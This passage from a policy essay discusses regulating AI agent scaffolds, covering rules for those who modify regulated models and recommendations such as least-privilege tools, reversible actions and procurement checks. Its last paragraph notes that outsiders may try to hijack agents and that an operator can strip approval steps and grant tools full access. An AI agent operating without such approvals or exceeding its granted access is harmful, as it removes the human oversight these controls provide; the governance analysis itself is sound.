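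Williams and colleagues recommend that governments issue guidance in any case, and that any regulation of upstream developers require them to consider how others might modify their models. Governments should also monitor actual harm and be ready to regulate some downstream developers if these measures are not enough. The rule they sketch for this would apply only to someone who modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly weakens its safeguards significantly or has other reason to believe the modification creates an unacceptable risk. That person would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable or under control.

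This rule suits scaffolds better than the one-third threshold does. One sign of unacceptable risk would be a large gain in the modified model's capability at tasks used in high-risk fields, which a scaffold can produce without any training. But the builder must have reason to believe there is a risk. A volunteer who tests a scaffold only on software repairs may not know that it also makes the model better at hacking, and a criminal who does know is unlikely to register.

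### Regulating the scaffold itself

A government could set requirements for the scaffold instead of deciding which developer is responsible for a modified model. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a 2026 report from the United Nations University's institute in Macau, Liu argues that many risks arise when software turns a model's output into action, so controls on the model alone can't manage them. Liu also counts the scaffold as part of an agent's capability and concludes that institutions should evaluate a model and its scaffold together.

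For institutions that build or buy agents, Liu recommends:

- documenting the scaffold's tools, permissions, memory and approval steps
- limiting each tool to the access it needs
- making actions that change something interruptible and reversible
- keeping the option to switch to another company's model.

When regulators and public bodies buy or certify a system, they should require evidence that its scaffold is safe, with stricter requirements for riskier uses. They should also treat skills, plugins and tool connections as part of the software supply chain, and fund open reference scaffolds that poorer institutions can inspect and adapt.

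These proposals work best when a buyer can refuse to purchase. A hospital could ask a supplier to list every action its agent can take without approval. If the hospital chose a volunteer's scaffold, there might be no supplier to ask, but its own staff or a contractor could examine the public code and write the documentation. The duty would then fall on the organisation that uses the scaffold, which is easier to identify than everyone who contributed to it.

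Purchasing rules have no effect on a scaffold that people download for themselves. A government could require authors to have a scaffold assessed before they publish it, but it would have trouble deciding which projects deserve the effort. OpenClaw, for example, drew little attention in its first two months. By the time a regulator could tell that such a project mattered, copies would be widespread. The operator of a registry such as ClawHub is easier to regulate than thousands of anonymous authors, though the registry's rules would not apply to files that people share elsewhere.

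Liu's technical measures also mainly protect an honest operator from mistakes and from outsiders who try to hijack the agent. They do little to stop an operator who wants to cause harm. Someone who downloads an open-source scaffold to attack other people's computers can delete the approval steps and give every tool full access.
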